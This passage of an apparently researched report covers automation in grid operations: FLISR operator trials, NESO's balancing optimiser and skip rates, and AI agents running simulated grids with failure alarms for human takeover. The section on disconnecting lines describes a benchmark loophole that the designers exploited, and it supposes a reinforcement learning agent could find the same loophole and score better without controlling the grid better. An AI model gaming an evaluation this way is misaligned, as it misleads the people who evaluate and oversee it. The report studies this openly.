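*Improving Grid Resilience through Informed Decision-making (IGRID)* (Burnham, Stamber and colleagues, 2016) tested how operators use FLISR's plans. The Sandia National Laboratories researchers recruited six operators from Green Mountain Power, Vermont's largest electric utility. Each operator faced five simulated outages on a model of the company's network. In three, Oracle's software offered a restoration plan that the operator could accept or reject, and in the other two it was meant to offer none. A former operator played the field crews and other callers. The test ended when every customer had power again.

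The researchers discarded three of the 30 trials because of errors in running them. In the other 27, they found no strong evidence that FLISR shortened restoration. The test was weak because the outages with FLISR differed from those without it, and some were harder than others. The operators had also only just learned the software, which their company did not yet use.

Most operators used the automatic plan as a guide for switching manually. In the outage that took longest on average, many disagreed with part of the plan, and some sent crews to switches that they could have operated remotely. FLISR may have saved so little time because the operators redid much of the work themselves.

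By contrast, one operator followed a plan the software displayed that was meant for a different outage, with switching nowhere near the fault. The operator took several minutes to notice and undo the mistake. In this example of automation bias, operator approval failed to stop the kind of error it is meant to catch.

The most experienced operator was the slowest. This operator checked every suggestion carefully but also took the longest to navigate the unfamiliar screens, and the interviews did not establish which mattered more. The fastest was a novice, but the second fastest was another operator rated as an expert, so experience did not consistently predict speed.

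An experiment with six operators provides very little evidence about any of this. Even if experience had no effect, the most experienced of the six would finish last one time in six. Only one operator is known to have received a wrong plan, and that operator followed it, which is compatible with operators following wrong plans anywhere from about 3 to 100 percent of the time. The experiment is useful for identifying possible failures, but not for estimating how often they happen.

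The experiment never let the automation restore supply by itself, so it could not support the report's conclusion that a person working manually "always outperforms the automation" in complex, stressful outages. The researchers also modelled a storm in which FLISR moves customers onto a feeder that then fails, while an experienced operator waits 40 minutes and plans for both faults together. This could happen, but the researchers chose the times in the model themselves. In Chattanooga's storm, which affected 56 feeders, automatic switching still helped tens of thousands of customers.

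Green Mountain Power's own records are more favourable to automation. Among 14,776 outages in 2014 and 2015, those on feeders with automatic equipment averaged 75 customer-hours of interruption, compared with 222 on other feeders. The difference is hard to interpret because Burnham and colleagues did not know whether the automatic functions were in use during any particular outage, and the feeders may have differed in other ways.

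### How utilities prepared for automatic mode

NSTAR moved to automatic switching in three stages. At first, operators planned each switching sequence and carried it out. In the second stage, software proposed the sequence and an operator had to approve it. In the third, the software carried out the sequence without approval. NSTAR tested all 166 of its restoration loops in the second stage and moved them to the third in 2013.

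During the middle stage, operator approval tests the software. Each outage lasts some minutes longer, but the utility learns whether an experienced operator would accept the software's plan for a real fault. Once the plans have proved reliable, the utility learns less from further approvals, but they prolong outages just as much. The U.S. Department of Energy does not report how many plans NSTAR's operators rejected or what success rate the company required, so another utility could copy the method but would have to set its own standard.

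DTE, a Michigan utility, was at an earlier stage in February 2026, when its FLISR software located faults automatically but only advised on how to isolate them. In 2023 it had begun a five-year programme to bring FLISR to all 3,300 of its feeders. DISTRIBUTECH's *Pioneering ADMS-FLISR Validation* (2026) describes how DTE's staff compare the software's results with real faults. They count a location as accurate if it is within 800 feet of the fault or in the same protection zone. When the software is wrong, they find out whether the network model, a measurement, a field device or the algorithm caused the error.

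Preparation also means fitting the software to the network. Vendors first offered Southern Company, which owned four utilities in the south-eastern United States, two or three standard feeder templates, but its feeder layouts varied so much that it needed 20. One of the four utilities, Georgia Power, built a simulator of the field equipment so that staff could test vendors' software and train operators away from the live network. In Chattanooga, engineers studied how many customers each extra switch would keep supplied and settled on an average of seven automatic switches per feeder. They left some manual switches in place because replacing them was impractical.

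A good switching plan also fails if the switches can't receive it. NSTAR found that its radio network did not reach all of its new equipment. Batteries in the field devices often fail, and the devices need frequent software upgrades, which staff then have to test. The utilities told the U.S. Department of Energy that they needed more expertise in databases, information systems and data analysis, and several found that field crews needed the most training. The study shows that much of this work happens long before a fault and that some of it is ongoing, but it has no staffing figures, so it cannot show whether automation reduced the total amount of skilled work.

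### Turning off automatic reclosing in fire weather

Sometimes a longer outage is the right decision. If a fallen tree is resting on a line, each attempt to restore power can cause a spark. A recloser that works as designed will still make these attempts when the grass is dry, because its rule does not account for that. In fire-prone areas, utilities may therefore block reclosing so that the line stays off until a crew has inspected it, as EPRI's *Reclose Blocking* explains. Brief faults that would have cleared themselves then become long outages.

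Some utilities block reclosing for the whole fire season, while others decide according to the weather. Black Hills Energy's *Operational Response* reports that staff can disable reclosing by area on days of high fire risk. Colorado Springs Utilities' *New equipment helps prevent wildfires* describes new hardware that lets operators change the settings from the control centre. On older reclosers without a communication link, a crew has to change the settings on site.

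When wildfire risk is high, PG&E makes its protection more sensitive, so that power goes off within a tenth of a second of a fault. One rule in PG&E's *Near-Term, Risk-Informed Wildfire Mitigation Strategies Guidebook for Utilities* (2024) applies these settings when the wind reaches 25 miles an hour, humidity is below 20 percent and the moisture in dead vegetation is below 9 percent. In the peak season, the criteria cover the conditions that historically accounted for 97 percent of the area burned and all of the property damage. Control centres can switch on most of the devices remotely. After an outage, PG&E aims to have someone at the site within an hour.

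Customers spend more time without power as a result. The average PG&E customer lost power for 153 minutes in 2020 and 276 in 2024, excluding the worst storm days, according to PG&E's *2024 Annual Electric Reliability Report* (2025). The company attributes the increase to both severe weather and its fire precautions, and says the precautions have significantly reduced the number of fires started by its equipment. The average fell to about 224 minutes in 2025 (PG&E, 2026). Outages under the sensitive settings lasted 137 minutes on average that year, against a target of 165, according to PG&E's *2025 WMP Annual Implementation Report*. Software programmed only to minimise CI and CMI would have left reclosing on, because neither measure includes fires.

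Software is taking over some of these decisions too. *Current Best Practices on Wildfire Risk Reduction* (Coleman, Chini and colleagues, 2026) lists automatic and semi-automatic changes to grid settings among the practices that utilities use or plan. EPRI notes that automatic blocking has no standard and that thresholds vary widely with how much risk a utility will accept. PG&E sometimes takes the more drastic step of shutting off power before any fault occurs. It uses machine learning to estimate how likely equipment is to fail and start a catastrophic fire, and staff then meet to decide whether a shutoff is necessary. When the weather improves, crews inspect the lines for damage before restoring power.

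## Balancing supply in Britain: manual dispatch compared with an optimiser

FLISR acts only when there is a fault, but supply and demand must be balanced continuously. NESO's control room took more than 200,000 balancing actions in June 2026, about one every 13 seconds, according to Dyke's *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps*. Operators used to choose and instruct every unit by hand. Since December 2023 they have had an optimiser for part of the work, and NESO publishes enough data to estimate how much it has helped.

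### Buying a change in output

Power companies in Britain trade electricity with one another until an hour before delivery. They then tell the National Energy System Operator (NESO) how much each of their units plans to generate or consume, and at what price they would change that plan. An offer is a price for generating more or consuming less, and a bid is a price for generating less or consuming more. During the final hour, NESO accepts bids and offers in a market called the Balancing Mechanism.

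Bukhsh and Bejan (2024), in *Balancing the great British electricity system*, give the example of a power station running at 50 megawatts when NESO needs 80 from 08:56 to 09:06. Its output can change by 5 megawatts a minute, so it has to start rising at 08:50. The station also needs five minutes' notice, so the operator must send the instruction by 08:45. It is back at 50 megawatts by 09:12, having supplied an extra 8 megawatt-hours.

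Waqquas Bukhsh said in Utility Week's *Opening up balancing to batteries* that sending one instruction by hand took about 40 seconds. On 18 December 2023, operators instructed six batteries by hand to get roughly 225 to 250 megawatts. On 14 January 2024, with the optimiser, they used 16 batteries for a similar amount. At 40 seconds each, six instructions take four minutes and 16 take almost eleven. An operator who has to correct the frequency quickly therefore has a good reason to choose fewer, larger batteries, even if some of the smaller ones are cheaper.

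At that speed, the 200,000 actions in June 2026 would have kept about three people typing around the clock. Operators also have to choose the units, and they often need many at once. Bukhsh thought hiring more people would not have solved the problem.

Batteries had a further disadvantage compared with gas power stations, because NESO did not know how much energy each battery had left. It therefore limited battery instructions to 15 minutes, as NESO's *Enhancing Energy Storage in the Balancing Mechanism* explains, and raised the limit to 30 minutes in March 2024. Ben Guest, who manages a battery fund for Gresham House, told Utility Week that operators seemed to regard any plant they had not reserved in advance as unavailable.

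### What the optimiser does

NESO, then called National Grid ESO, launched its Open Balancing Platform on 12 December 2023. The platform's first function, bulk dispatch, covers batteries and other units smaller than 50 megawatts. It uses mathematical optimisation, not a learned model. Loukarakis and Dolan (2024), in *Balancing Programme Optimisation Stakeholder Focus Group*, describe the process:

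1. An older program calculates a target output for each zone. A zone is a group of units, such as all the batteries, that NESO manages together to spread the workload.
2. Operators review the state of the grid, allow for risks, and enter an upper and a lower limit for the power they want from the zone over time.
3. The optimiser calculates an output for every unit, minute by minute, in about 60 seconds.
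4. Another program converts these outputs into instructions that follow the market's rules.
5. Operators look over the list. They can approve it, or remove some units and run the optimiser again.
6. The platform sends all the approved instructions together.

In simplified form, the optimiser solves this problem, where *u* is a unit and *t* is a minute:

minimise Σ cost(*u*, *t*), subject to lower limit(*t*) ≤ Σ output(*u*, *t*) ≤ upper limit(*t*)

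Units are also constrained by how fast they can change their output, how long they must run and how much energy they can deliver, so the unit with the lowest price is not always the cheapest to use. Suppose NESO needs 20 megawatts for 10 minutes. A unit priced at £100 per megawatt-hour that has to run for 30 minutes costs £1,000, while a unit priced at £150 that can stop after 10 minutes costs £500.

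This is a human-in-the-loop system, although the operator approves instructions in batches rather than individually. The optimiser replaces human choice only in selecting units within a zone, although Bukhsh, who wrote it, told Utility Week, "We have taken out that human element." If the operators request 100 megawatts from batteries and 200 from gas stations, the optimiser will pick the cheapest 100 megawatts of batteries, even if another 200 from batteries would cost less than the gas. People also decide beforehand which large power stations should start and stop.

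Loukarakis and Melchor (2025), in *Optimisation Stakeholder Focus Group*, show that operators can still have a lot of work to do when they use an optimiser. One operator needed five runs of the optimiser and some manual instructions to reach the target for the small-unit zone, while the requirement grew from about 300 megawatts to 650. Operators declined some of the most expensive units the optimiser had selected, which saves money only if the power turns out not to be needed or something cheaper becomes available in time.

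The optimiser also skipped cheap units, so removing the operator would not prevent every skip. Its five solutions were within 0.2 to 7 percent of the lowest possible cost. In a month of ordinary runs, it found the cheapest solution within its time limit in about 80 percent of cases for batteries and about 50 percent for small units. A faster version, for urgent frequency corrections, did so in about 90 percent of cases for batteries and about 80 percent for small units.

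### Two expensive mistakes

According to the January edition of Modo Energy's *Balancing Mechanism* (2024), NESO stopped using bulk dispatch for batteries after three days because it had accepted small amounts of energy at up to £99,000 per megawatt-hour. Paul Mason of the battery developer Harmony Energy suspected that owners set such prices when they do not want their batteries to run.

The cause was a programming error. When an instruction crossed from one half-hour trading period into the next, the optimiser used only the later period's price. The same wrong figure went to the software that should have warned operators about high prices, so their approval was a poor safeguard. NESO fixed the error and started again on 8 January 2024.

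The other mistake, later that month, began when operators requested so much power that the optimiser, working as designed, had to use very expensive offers. The existing warnings were inadequate, and NESO improved them in February.

### How NESO measures skips

A skip occurs when NESO uses a more expensive unit instead of a cheaper one that is available. NESO's *Battery Storage & Skip Rates Webinar* (2025) describes a method NESO developed with the consultancy LCP Delta. For each five-minute period, analysts rank the available units by price and find the cheapest combination that would have met the need. Energy in that combination is "in merit".

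skip rate = in-merit energy that NESO did not use ÷ all in-merit energy

Suppose NESO needs 6 megawatt-hours:

| Unit | Available (MWh) | Price (£/MWh) | In merit (MWh) | Used (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery A | 4 | 80 | 4 | 4 |
| Battery B | 2 | 90 | 2 | 0 |
| Gas station C | 10 | 120 | 0 | 2 |

NESO has skipped 2 of the 6 megawatt-hours, so the skip rate is 33 percent. It has paid £560 instead of £500.

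If a congested line would have blocked battery B's power, the method excludes B. Gas station C then becomes the next cheapest choice, and the skip rate falls to zero. But suppose the operator saved B's energy for the evening, when it replaced power costing £200 per megawatt-hour. This costs an extra £60 now and saves £220 later, yet the method still gives a skip rate of 33 percent. NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum Q&A Document* confirms that holding batteries back for later counts as skipping them.

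The percentage also depends on what NESO includes in the total. In one half-hour on 1 February 2025, the 14.56 megawatt-hours of skipped offers were 28 percent of the energy used purely for balancing, but 5 percent of the total when actions taken for network reasons were included. NESO's public dashboard leaves out the network actions. The method also excludes units that need more than about half an hour's notice.

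Older figures are not comparable. Modo Energy calculated that NESO used only 6.5 percent of the cheaper battery energy available in February 2024, but the available total included energy that NESO did not need. By LCP Delta's method, NESO skipped 81 percent of in-merit battery offers and 77 percent of bids between January and July 2024. According to NESO's *Skip rates*, NESO lacks the data to apply its current method to any period before December 2024.

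### More battery energy in early 2024

Holness-Mckenzie (2024) found in *How are individual batteries performing in the Open Balancing Platform?* that NESO dispatched 47 percent more battery energy in the eight weeks after the January relaunch than in the eight weeks before. Only about half of the battery energy went through the new platform, and operators instructed the rest in other ways.

The software had a modest effect at first. In the first week, the number of instructions to batteries doubled, but the amount of energy rose by only 8 percent, because operators were spreading roughly the same requirement over more batteries. Guest complained of "loads and loads of trades" that were "absolutely tiny".

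Then, on 5 February, NESO assigned an additional operator to dispatch batteries with the same tool. Instructions rose from 591 to 1,259 a day, and the energy dispatched over the rest of the month was 33 percent higher than in the earlier weeks after the relaunch, according to the March edition of Modo Energy's *Balancing Mechanism* (2024).

The eight weeks therefore divide into about four without the additional operator and four with. If the second four were 33 percent higher than the first, an average increase of 47 percent implies increases of about 26 percent before the operator arrived and 68 percent afterwards. Even the 26 percent may overstate the software's effect, because the daily average rose by only 12 percent between December and January. The additional operator thus appears to have mattered at least as much as the initial software change. This estimate is rough because the weather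 and the need for balancing also changed, and the existing operators were still learning the tool.

The software changed which batteries NESO used. Before the relaunch, NESO was more likely to choose larger batteries. Afterwards, Holness-Mckenzie found no correlation between a battery's size and how often NESO used it, and a much stronger one with price, as we would expect if the 40-second instruction had been limiting the use of small batteries. The additional operator may have contributed, but could hardly have sent 1,259 instructions a day by hand in addition to the other operators' work.

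The 30-minute rule and Balancing Reserve, a new service that pays units in advance to be available, both started in March 2024, after the eight weeks had ended, so neither can explain the 47 percent. They may well have affected later results. The growing number of batteries may also have affected them, which makes total energy a poor long-term measure. Dyke says battery energy has increased by more than 1,000 percent since the platform's launch, but the fleet also grew over that period, from about 5 gigawatts in late 2024 to 7.5 at the end of 2025.

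### Fewer skips by 2026

The average skip rate for batteries fell from 49 percent in the first half of 2025 to 38 percent in the first half of 2026, according to ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform*. Comparing the same months of each year reduces seasonal effects.

Bulk dispatch was already running in both periods, so its introduction cannot explain this fall. NESO credits updates to the platform and new tools that show operators the current skip rate and which units to instruct next. The skip rate for pumped storage, in which hydropower stations store energy by pumping water uphill, fell almost as much, from 59 to 49 percent. In June 2025 the optimiser still covered only batteries and small units, and operators instructed pumped storage by hand. The similar fall suggests that better information and working practices helped across the control room,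 though NESO was also planning to bring pumped storage onto the platform.

Staffing also changed. In late 2024, NESO promised to train additional full-time dispatch engineers (the operators who instruct units) and to have them working day and night by spring 2025, so they would have started during the first of the two half-years. In November 2025, it also changed how batteries report their availability. No published figure separates the effects of these changes, and Dyke says that no single change was responsible.

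### What skips cost

In January 2026, NESO estimated that skips cost £2.9 million a month. The estimate covers January to September 2025 and includes only actions taken to balance energy, not to relieve the network. LCP Delta's *Materiality of skip rates* (2025) reproduced the calculation and got a monthly average of £2.95 million, but did not check NESO's underlying data.

Within that scope, the figure is probably too high. The calculation treats each five-minute period separately, assumes that operators know exactly how much power they will need, and lets batteries discharge more often than they really could. Limiting batteries to one full cycle a day would cut the estimate by about 25 percent. Even a perfect optimiser would therefore probably have saved less than £35 million a year on this part of balancing. The estimate excludes savings on network actions, which could be larger.

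Over the nine months, skips raised payments to pumped storage by £15.6 million compared with the cheapest choices. They cut payments to large combined-cycle gas stations by £11.2 million and raised payments to other gas plants by about £5.5 million. These figures are payments, not profits, but they don't suggest a simple shift of money from batteries to gas or a general preference for large gas stations.

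### When a skip saves money

Congestion can make the cheapest action expensive. Suppose a battery behind a congested line sells 20 megawatt-hours to a customer for £80 per megawatt-hour. The line cannot carry the power, so NESO accepts the owner's bid to pay £60 per megawatt-hour not to deliver it. The owner keeps the other £20 and makes £400. The battery is still full, so the owner can sell the same energy again for the next half-hour, and NESO again has to buy replacement power elsewhere.

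Critchley (2026), in *UK*, reports that the trade union Prospect regards this repeated selling as a rip-off. NESO calls it rational for the owner but unhelpful for the grid. Operators sometimes refuse the battery's bid and turn down another unit, because that costs less over the whole period of congestion. An optimiser that plans only an hour or so ahead could easily miss this saving. In October 2026, NESO began consulting on fixed rules, such as turning to generators before batteries or limiting how often it uses each battery during a period of congestion. Such rules would replace some of the operators' case-by-case judgement.

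Missing data causes other skips. In October 2025 the regulator, Ofgem, approved a rule change that requires battery owners to tell NESO how much energy they can deliver or absorb. The deadline was 5 November 2026. With this information, operators and software can plan beyond the next 30 minutes.

### The owners' complaint and the role of staff

Battery developers complained in 2024 that NESO was ignoring cheaper batteries in favour of gas. Their data showed that NESO skipped some sites 90 percent of the time during congestion, according to Energy-Storage.News' *UK's Electricity System Operator 'underusing' battery storage to solve network constraints*. They argued that consumers paid more and clean energy was wasted. Replying to an open letter that September, NESO admitted that it could have acted faster and that its actions had "not gone far enough". It also accepted that its systems had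 not kept up with the number of new units, but maintained that some skips were necessary.

Network limits alone could not explain such high skip rates, since the method already excludes many skips caused by those limits. But a 90 percent skip rate during congestion is weak evidence of bad decisions, because the cheapest battery is most likely to be the wrong choice when the network is congested.

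The improvement since then came from both software and staff. Software took over selecting individual batteries and made small ones practical to use. NESO then gave its operators better information and added more operators, who used the software more often. The evidence suggests that operators can make fewer decisions per instruction, but it does not show that the control room needs fewer people.

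Operators reviewed the optimiser's instructions throughout, so the results can't be compared with those of unapproved instructions and provide little evidence about whether approval is still worthwhile. NESO could learn more by recording every list the optimiser proposes and calculating afterwards whether the operators' changes saved money or prevented a network problem.

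## AI agents running simulated grids alone

Researchers can remove the operators from a simulated grid and let the software fail, which they can't do in NESO's control room. The best-known tests are the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions, which RTE launched in 2019 (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Entrants write an agent, a program that runs a grid in RTE's open-source simulator, Grid2Op, with nobody approving its actions. Some agents use machine learning, some use optimisation or written rules, and many combine them.

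### The rules of the simulated grid

Grid2Op advances in five-minute steps. At each step, the agent receives the flow on every line, the production and consumption at each substation, and a list of lines out of service. In the 2023 edition, it also received a forecast for the next hour, according to Artelys' *White paper L2RPN 2023* (2024). That edition used a standard test network with 118 buses (points where lines and other equipment connect). TU Delft counts more than 4,000 observed values and more than 70,000 possible actions.

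The agent can do four things:

- change the topology, by switching a line or rearranging the connections inside a substation
- redispatch power stations (change their output)
- curtail wind and solar power
- charge or discharge storage.

Topology actions cost almost nothing, but there are many of them. Each substation has two busbars, metal bars that join whatever is connected to them. Moving some lines to the second bar splits the substation in two. A substation with ten connections has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 arrangements, or 512 if those that differ only by swapping the two bars are counted once, and each arrangement can affect lines far away.

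The agent's main concern is line loading:

loading = current ÷ the line's limit

A line with a limit of 500 amps that carries 550 has a loading of 1.1. Under the 2026 rules, a line can stay above 1 for three steps, or 15 minutes, and trips if the overload continues. A line above 2 trips at once, which may overload other lines and trip them too. After changing a line or substation, the agent must wait three steps before changing it again.

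In the 2021 competition, a run ended as soon as any substation lost supply. The 2026 runs ended early when the simulator could find no valid power flow, or when it could not fit the agent's redispatch within the power stations' limits while keeping supply and demand balanced.

### Learning, tree search and optimisation

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error on many simulated weeks, with rewards for results such as keeping the grid running for another time step. Once trained, it can choose an action almost instantly, but in its basic form it does not check what the action will do. Tree search tries out sequences of actions in simulation before choosing one, much as a chess program does. The third approach uses optimisation to find promising actions, simulates each for a short time and picks the best.

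In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) compared the first two approaches on a 14-bus grid. Each scenario lasted 8,064 steps, or four weeks.

| Method | Average share of the four weeks survived |
|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 10.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, redispatch only | 20.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, topology only | 40.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, tuned and with added rules | 91.8% |
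| Tree search without guidance on where to look | 89.5% |
| Tree search, standard version | 92.8% |
| Tree search, rewarded only for survival | 98.4% |

Much of the success evidently comes from looking ahead, since tree search survived almost 90 percent of the time with no hints about which sequences to try. The choice of reward mattered even more, as tree search survived only 56 percent of the time with a reward that mixed several objectives. These figures are the peaks each method reached during training, so they somewhat overstate performance, and the grid was tiny, with 20 lines.

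Learning is most useful for saving time. In *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, Dogoulis and Cordy (2026) trained a neural network to predict how heavily loaded the lines would be after each action, and used the predictions to shortlist actions. On a 36-substation grid with 66,978 actions, their agent earned 94.6 percent as much reward as a program that simulated every action one step ahead. The agent took 0.9 milliseconds per step, compared with 184 for the program.

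No single approach has dominated the competitions. According to Zetto and colleagues, a tree search won in 2022 and reinforcement learning with added rules won in 2023. Agents with no reinforcement learning took several top-three places.

### The 2026 challenge

The AI4REALNET project planned a competition in each of its three fields for 2026, according to AI4REALNET's *AI Competitions*. The grid challenge used a 118-bus network with 186 lines and 62 generators. Each scenario lasted a week. The score combined two parts, each between −100 and 100:

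score = 0.8 × operating-cost score + 0.2 × low-carbon score

An agent's operating cost score is −100 if it fails immediately and 0 if it does as well as an agent that never acts. The low-carbon score rises with the share of available renewable energy the grid uses. An agent with 65 for cost and 62 for carbon would score 64.4 overall, but this does not mean it survived 64 percent of the time.

Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, entered a controller that uses optimisation and simulation, with no learned decision rule. When it forecasts heavy loading, it works as follows:

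1. It collects possible topology actions from a library prepared in advance and from the area around the overloaded line.
2. Optimisers propose changes to generation, curtailment and storage.
3. The controller simulates each candidate for ten minutes, assuming that it takes no further action.
4. It ranks the candidates by line loading, lost renewable energy and redispatch cost, and combines the best ones from different regions if that improves the result.

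The controller completed 189 of the 208 final scenarios and scored 64.39. In the earlier validation phase, it completed only 184 of 208 but scored 72.93. Krame Kadurha and colleagues have not found the reason. They compare their entry with the rest of the top five only on speed. Their controller needed 17,384 seconds of computing for the 208 validation weeks, and the other four needed between 6,744 and 57,763. One of the four had a better ratio of score to computing time, but a lower score. The paper does not give the other entrants' methods, scores or completed scenarios, so readers cannot tell whether a learned agent did better.

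The team tested three machine learning models inside its own controller. One that proposed extra actions made no detectable difference, and one that ranked the candidate actions only matched the hand-written formula. The third, which chose actions directly, performed worse after training than before. These results don't establish how well learned control works in general.

The most informative results come from 764 local scenarios, on which the team switched off one component at a time.

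| Controller | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|
| Full controller | 706 |
| Without preparation for scheduled outages | 689 |
| Without deliberately opening lines to prevent attacks | 679 |
| Without OptimCVXPY, one of its dispatch optimisers | 631 |
| OptimCVXPY alone | 70 |
| Doing nothing | 152 |
| Only reconnecting lines | 92 |

OptimCVXPY was the most valuable component tested, but on its own it performed worse than doing nothing, mostly because its redispatch became impossible to carry out. In the full controller, a simulation checks its proposals before they take effect. This check did what an operator's approval is supposed to do, in well under a second. On a real grid, it would work only as well as the simulation's model of that grid.

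The controller ran without people, but it relied heavily on its designers' judgement. Looking ten minutes ahead misses dangers that build up slowly, so the designers added rules that prepare for scheduled outages an hour ahead and keep power stations able to reduce output. They also wrote a special rule for two especially dangerous lines, stored 907 arrangements for 40 substations, and used 33 evaluations of 14 versions to decide which mechanisms to keep. The same procedures could rebuild the libraries of arrangements for another network, but someone would have to check that the thresholds and special rules suited it.

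The controller was fast enough for a grid of this size. It made 99 percent of its decisions in less than 0.77 seconds, and the slowest took 10.2 seconds. Computing time grows with the number of buses to the power of 1.5, according to the team's formula, so a grid with 50 times as many buses would take about 350 times as long to evaluate the same number of candidates. A decision that took 0.77 seconds would then take about four and a half minutes, almost the whole five-minute step, unless the utility used more computers or a learned shortlist of candidates.

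### Preventing attacks by disconnecting lines

The benchmark includes an opponent, a program that disconnects lines without warning to imitate faults and sabotage. It has a list of 6 to 10 target lines in each of the network's three regions. It plans an attack in each region every 32 hours on average, and each attack disconnects a line for about two hours. But if any line on a region's list is already out of service, the opponent cancels the attack. It then cancels the next planned attack at its next check, rather than 32 hours later, and continues until the region has none left. Each region has only about five planned attacks a week, so one disconnected line can soon use them all up.

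Krame Kadurha and colleagues took advantage of this with a controller that keeps one listed line in each region disconnected whenever loading permits. They picked lines whose removal would strain the others least without splitting the network. Across the 764 local runs, the controller faced 62 attacks, or about one every 12 weeks. When the team stopped it from opening these lines, it faced 2,378, or about three a week.

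The policy cut the number of failed runs from 85 to 58. Its benefit in the benchmark is probably larger than that difference, because the comparison version also left some lines disconnected after they went out, which cancels attacks too. Even so, the comparison version completed 89 percent of its scenarios while facing three attacks a week, so the controller's good result does not come mainly from this loophole.

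On a real grid, the policy would not have this benefit. Lightning can still strike a region where one line is already out, and the missing line leaves less spare capacity when another fails. Krame Kadurha and colleagues point out that an attacker who could choose a different target might exploit this weakness.

The same rule penalises good practice. Operators normally reconnect a line once it is safe to do so, but in the benchmark each reconnection could make a region open to attack again. A policy that only reconnected lines faced almost three times as many attacks as one that did nothing, and completed 92 scenarios rather than 152.

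The designers understood this loophole, measured its effect and published it. A reinforcement learning agent could find the same loophole by trial and error, and its developers might mistake the higher score for better grid control. The organisers could close the loophole by letting the opponent attack any listed line that is still in service.

### About five failures per simulated year

The controller failed in 19 of 208 one-week scenarios. Failed runs stopped early, so it ran for between 189 and 208 weeks in total, which gives about five failures a year. Because so few failures can vary by chance, the true rate could plausibly be between roughly three and eight a year.

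Five of these simulated failures a year are not equivalent to five national blackouts, because a run can end over a problem in one small part of the network. The results do not show how many customers would have lost power. Of the 58 failures in the local tests, seven occurred because the redispatch was impossible. On a real grid, automatic generation control and reserve power stations might have covered the difference. The agent also cannot disconnect some customers to keep the rest supplied, and no operator can step in.

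The difficulty of the scenarios also affects the simulated failure rate. Doing nothing failed in four-fifths of the local runs, so most of those weeks needed intervention. But the controller did not face most of the surprise outages that the benchmark was meant to include. Some of these differences make the failure rate too high and others make it too low, and nobody has measured their combined effect.

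None of the experiments described here compared agents with trained operators facing the same scenarios, which would be the fairest comparison. They compared agents with one another, with simple policies and with exhaustive simulation, so the results cannot establish whether any agent would outperform a control room.

### Warning a person before failing

An agent that sometimes fails could still be useful if it gave an operator enough warning to take over. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition that tested whether agents could give such a warning. Agents ran a third of the 118-bus network through 24 one-week scenarios and had to raise an alarm when they expected to fail. Alarms counted for 30 percent of the score and operating cost for 70 percent.

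No operator took part. The organisers represented the operator's attention as a budget of up to three units. Each alarm used one unit, and the budget recovered by 1.5 units a day, so an agent that raised too many alarms could be unable to send an important one.

An alarm had to name one of three regions and arrive between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure. The organisers considered later alarms useless because the operator would have no time to study the problem. An agent received 100 points for a scenario if it did not fail, and −200 if it failed without a valid alarm. Otherwise, its score was:

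alarm score = 100 × (1 − (*d* ÷ 25)²) × *a*

Here *d* is the number of minutes between the alarm and the ideal time, which is 35 minutes before the failure, and *a* is 1 for the right region and 0.67 for the wrong one. The paper prints the formula without the square, but its results match the formula only when the square is included. An alarm for the wrong region 45 minutes before the failure would score 56.

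The winning agent combined learned models with simulation, while the runner-up relied mainly on written rules and simulation. Each failed in 8 of the 24 scenarios. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its failures and the runner-up before four, so seven of the 16 failures came without a usable warning. In six of those seven, the agent's last alarm came only ten minutes before the failure, often just after an attack on a high-voltage line.

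The alarms were also poor at locating the problem. The published scores imply that only one of the nine valid alarms gave the right region, while random guessing would have got about three right.

Many alarms were not followed by a failure. The winner raised 0.63 a day and the runner-up 0.78. Over the time they ran, the winner raised about 17 alarms for each failure it warned of in time, and the runner-up 26. Some of these alarms may have concerned real dangers that the agent then averted, but an operator would still have had to investigate them.

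A further experiment by Marot and colleagues suggests that better agents may be harder to supervise. A simple rule-based alarm warned of 14 out of 24 failures when attached to an agent that did nothing, and an improved version warned of 21. When attached to a capable agent, the same alarms warned of only 10 and 13. A capable agent handles the obvious problems itself, so the remaining failures are harder to foresee. This is a serious difficulty for keeping a human on the loop, although 24 scenarios are too few to measure it precisely.

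AI4REALNET has continued this work. Bessa's *AINETUS* describes a tool in the project's software that predicts when an agent will fail. The 2021 competition did not test the operator's side of a handover, because nobody had to respond to the alarms. Ten minutes might be enough time to respond only if the operator has already been following events.

### What the simulator leaves out

Competition organisers have to simplify, and some of their simplifications remove the problems that take up much of an operator's day.

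| | In the competitions | On a real grid |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The agent receives the complete state of the network | Measurements are incomplete and sometimes wrong |
| Time | The simulator calculates steady flows every five minutes | Frequency and voltage can become dangerous within seconds |
| Surprise faults | The opponent disconnects at most one listed line per region at a time | A storm can damage several lines or a whole substation |
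| Instructions | Equipment carries out every valid instruction | Switches and communication links can fail |
| Emergencies | The agent cannot shed load, and the run ends at failure | Relays and operators shed load, and operators restore supply afterwards |
| Other people | There are none | Repair crews, power stations and neighbouring control rooms call with news and requests |

The agents also benefit from an unusually accurate model of the grid. When the 2026 controller tests an action, it uses the same kind of power-flow calculation as the simulated grid. Its predictions can still be wrong about the weather, demand or the next attack, but not because someone entered the wrong limit for a transformer. A utility's model of its own network will contain some errors like that, and they can let a harmful action pass a simulated check.

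Performance may not carry over to other grids either. *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (2026) still lists safety and generalisation among the challenges for these agents. Krame Kadurha and colleagues tested their controller on one network with one kind of opponent and call for tests on others.

Moving the controller from its developers' computers to the competition platform caused a fault. The controller estimates how a change in one place will affect the flow on each line, and these estimates should change whenever the topology does. On the competition platform, the code read a copy of the grid that the platform never updated, so it used the estimates for the starting topology throughout the week. The resulting proposals were still screened in simulation, which probably limited the damage. A utility would need engineers who could find such a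 mismatch before the software controlled a real grid.

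## How operators perform when AI advises them

In the simulations, nobody could take over from the agents. In a real control room, an operator decides whether to follow the software's advice and may have to take control when the software fails. Both tasks require the operator to judge software that is usually right.

### Why supervision gets harder as automation improves

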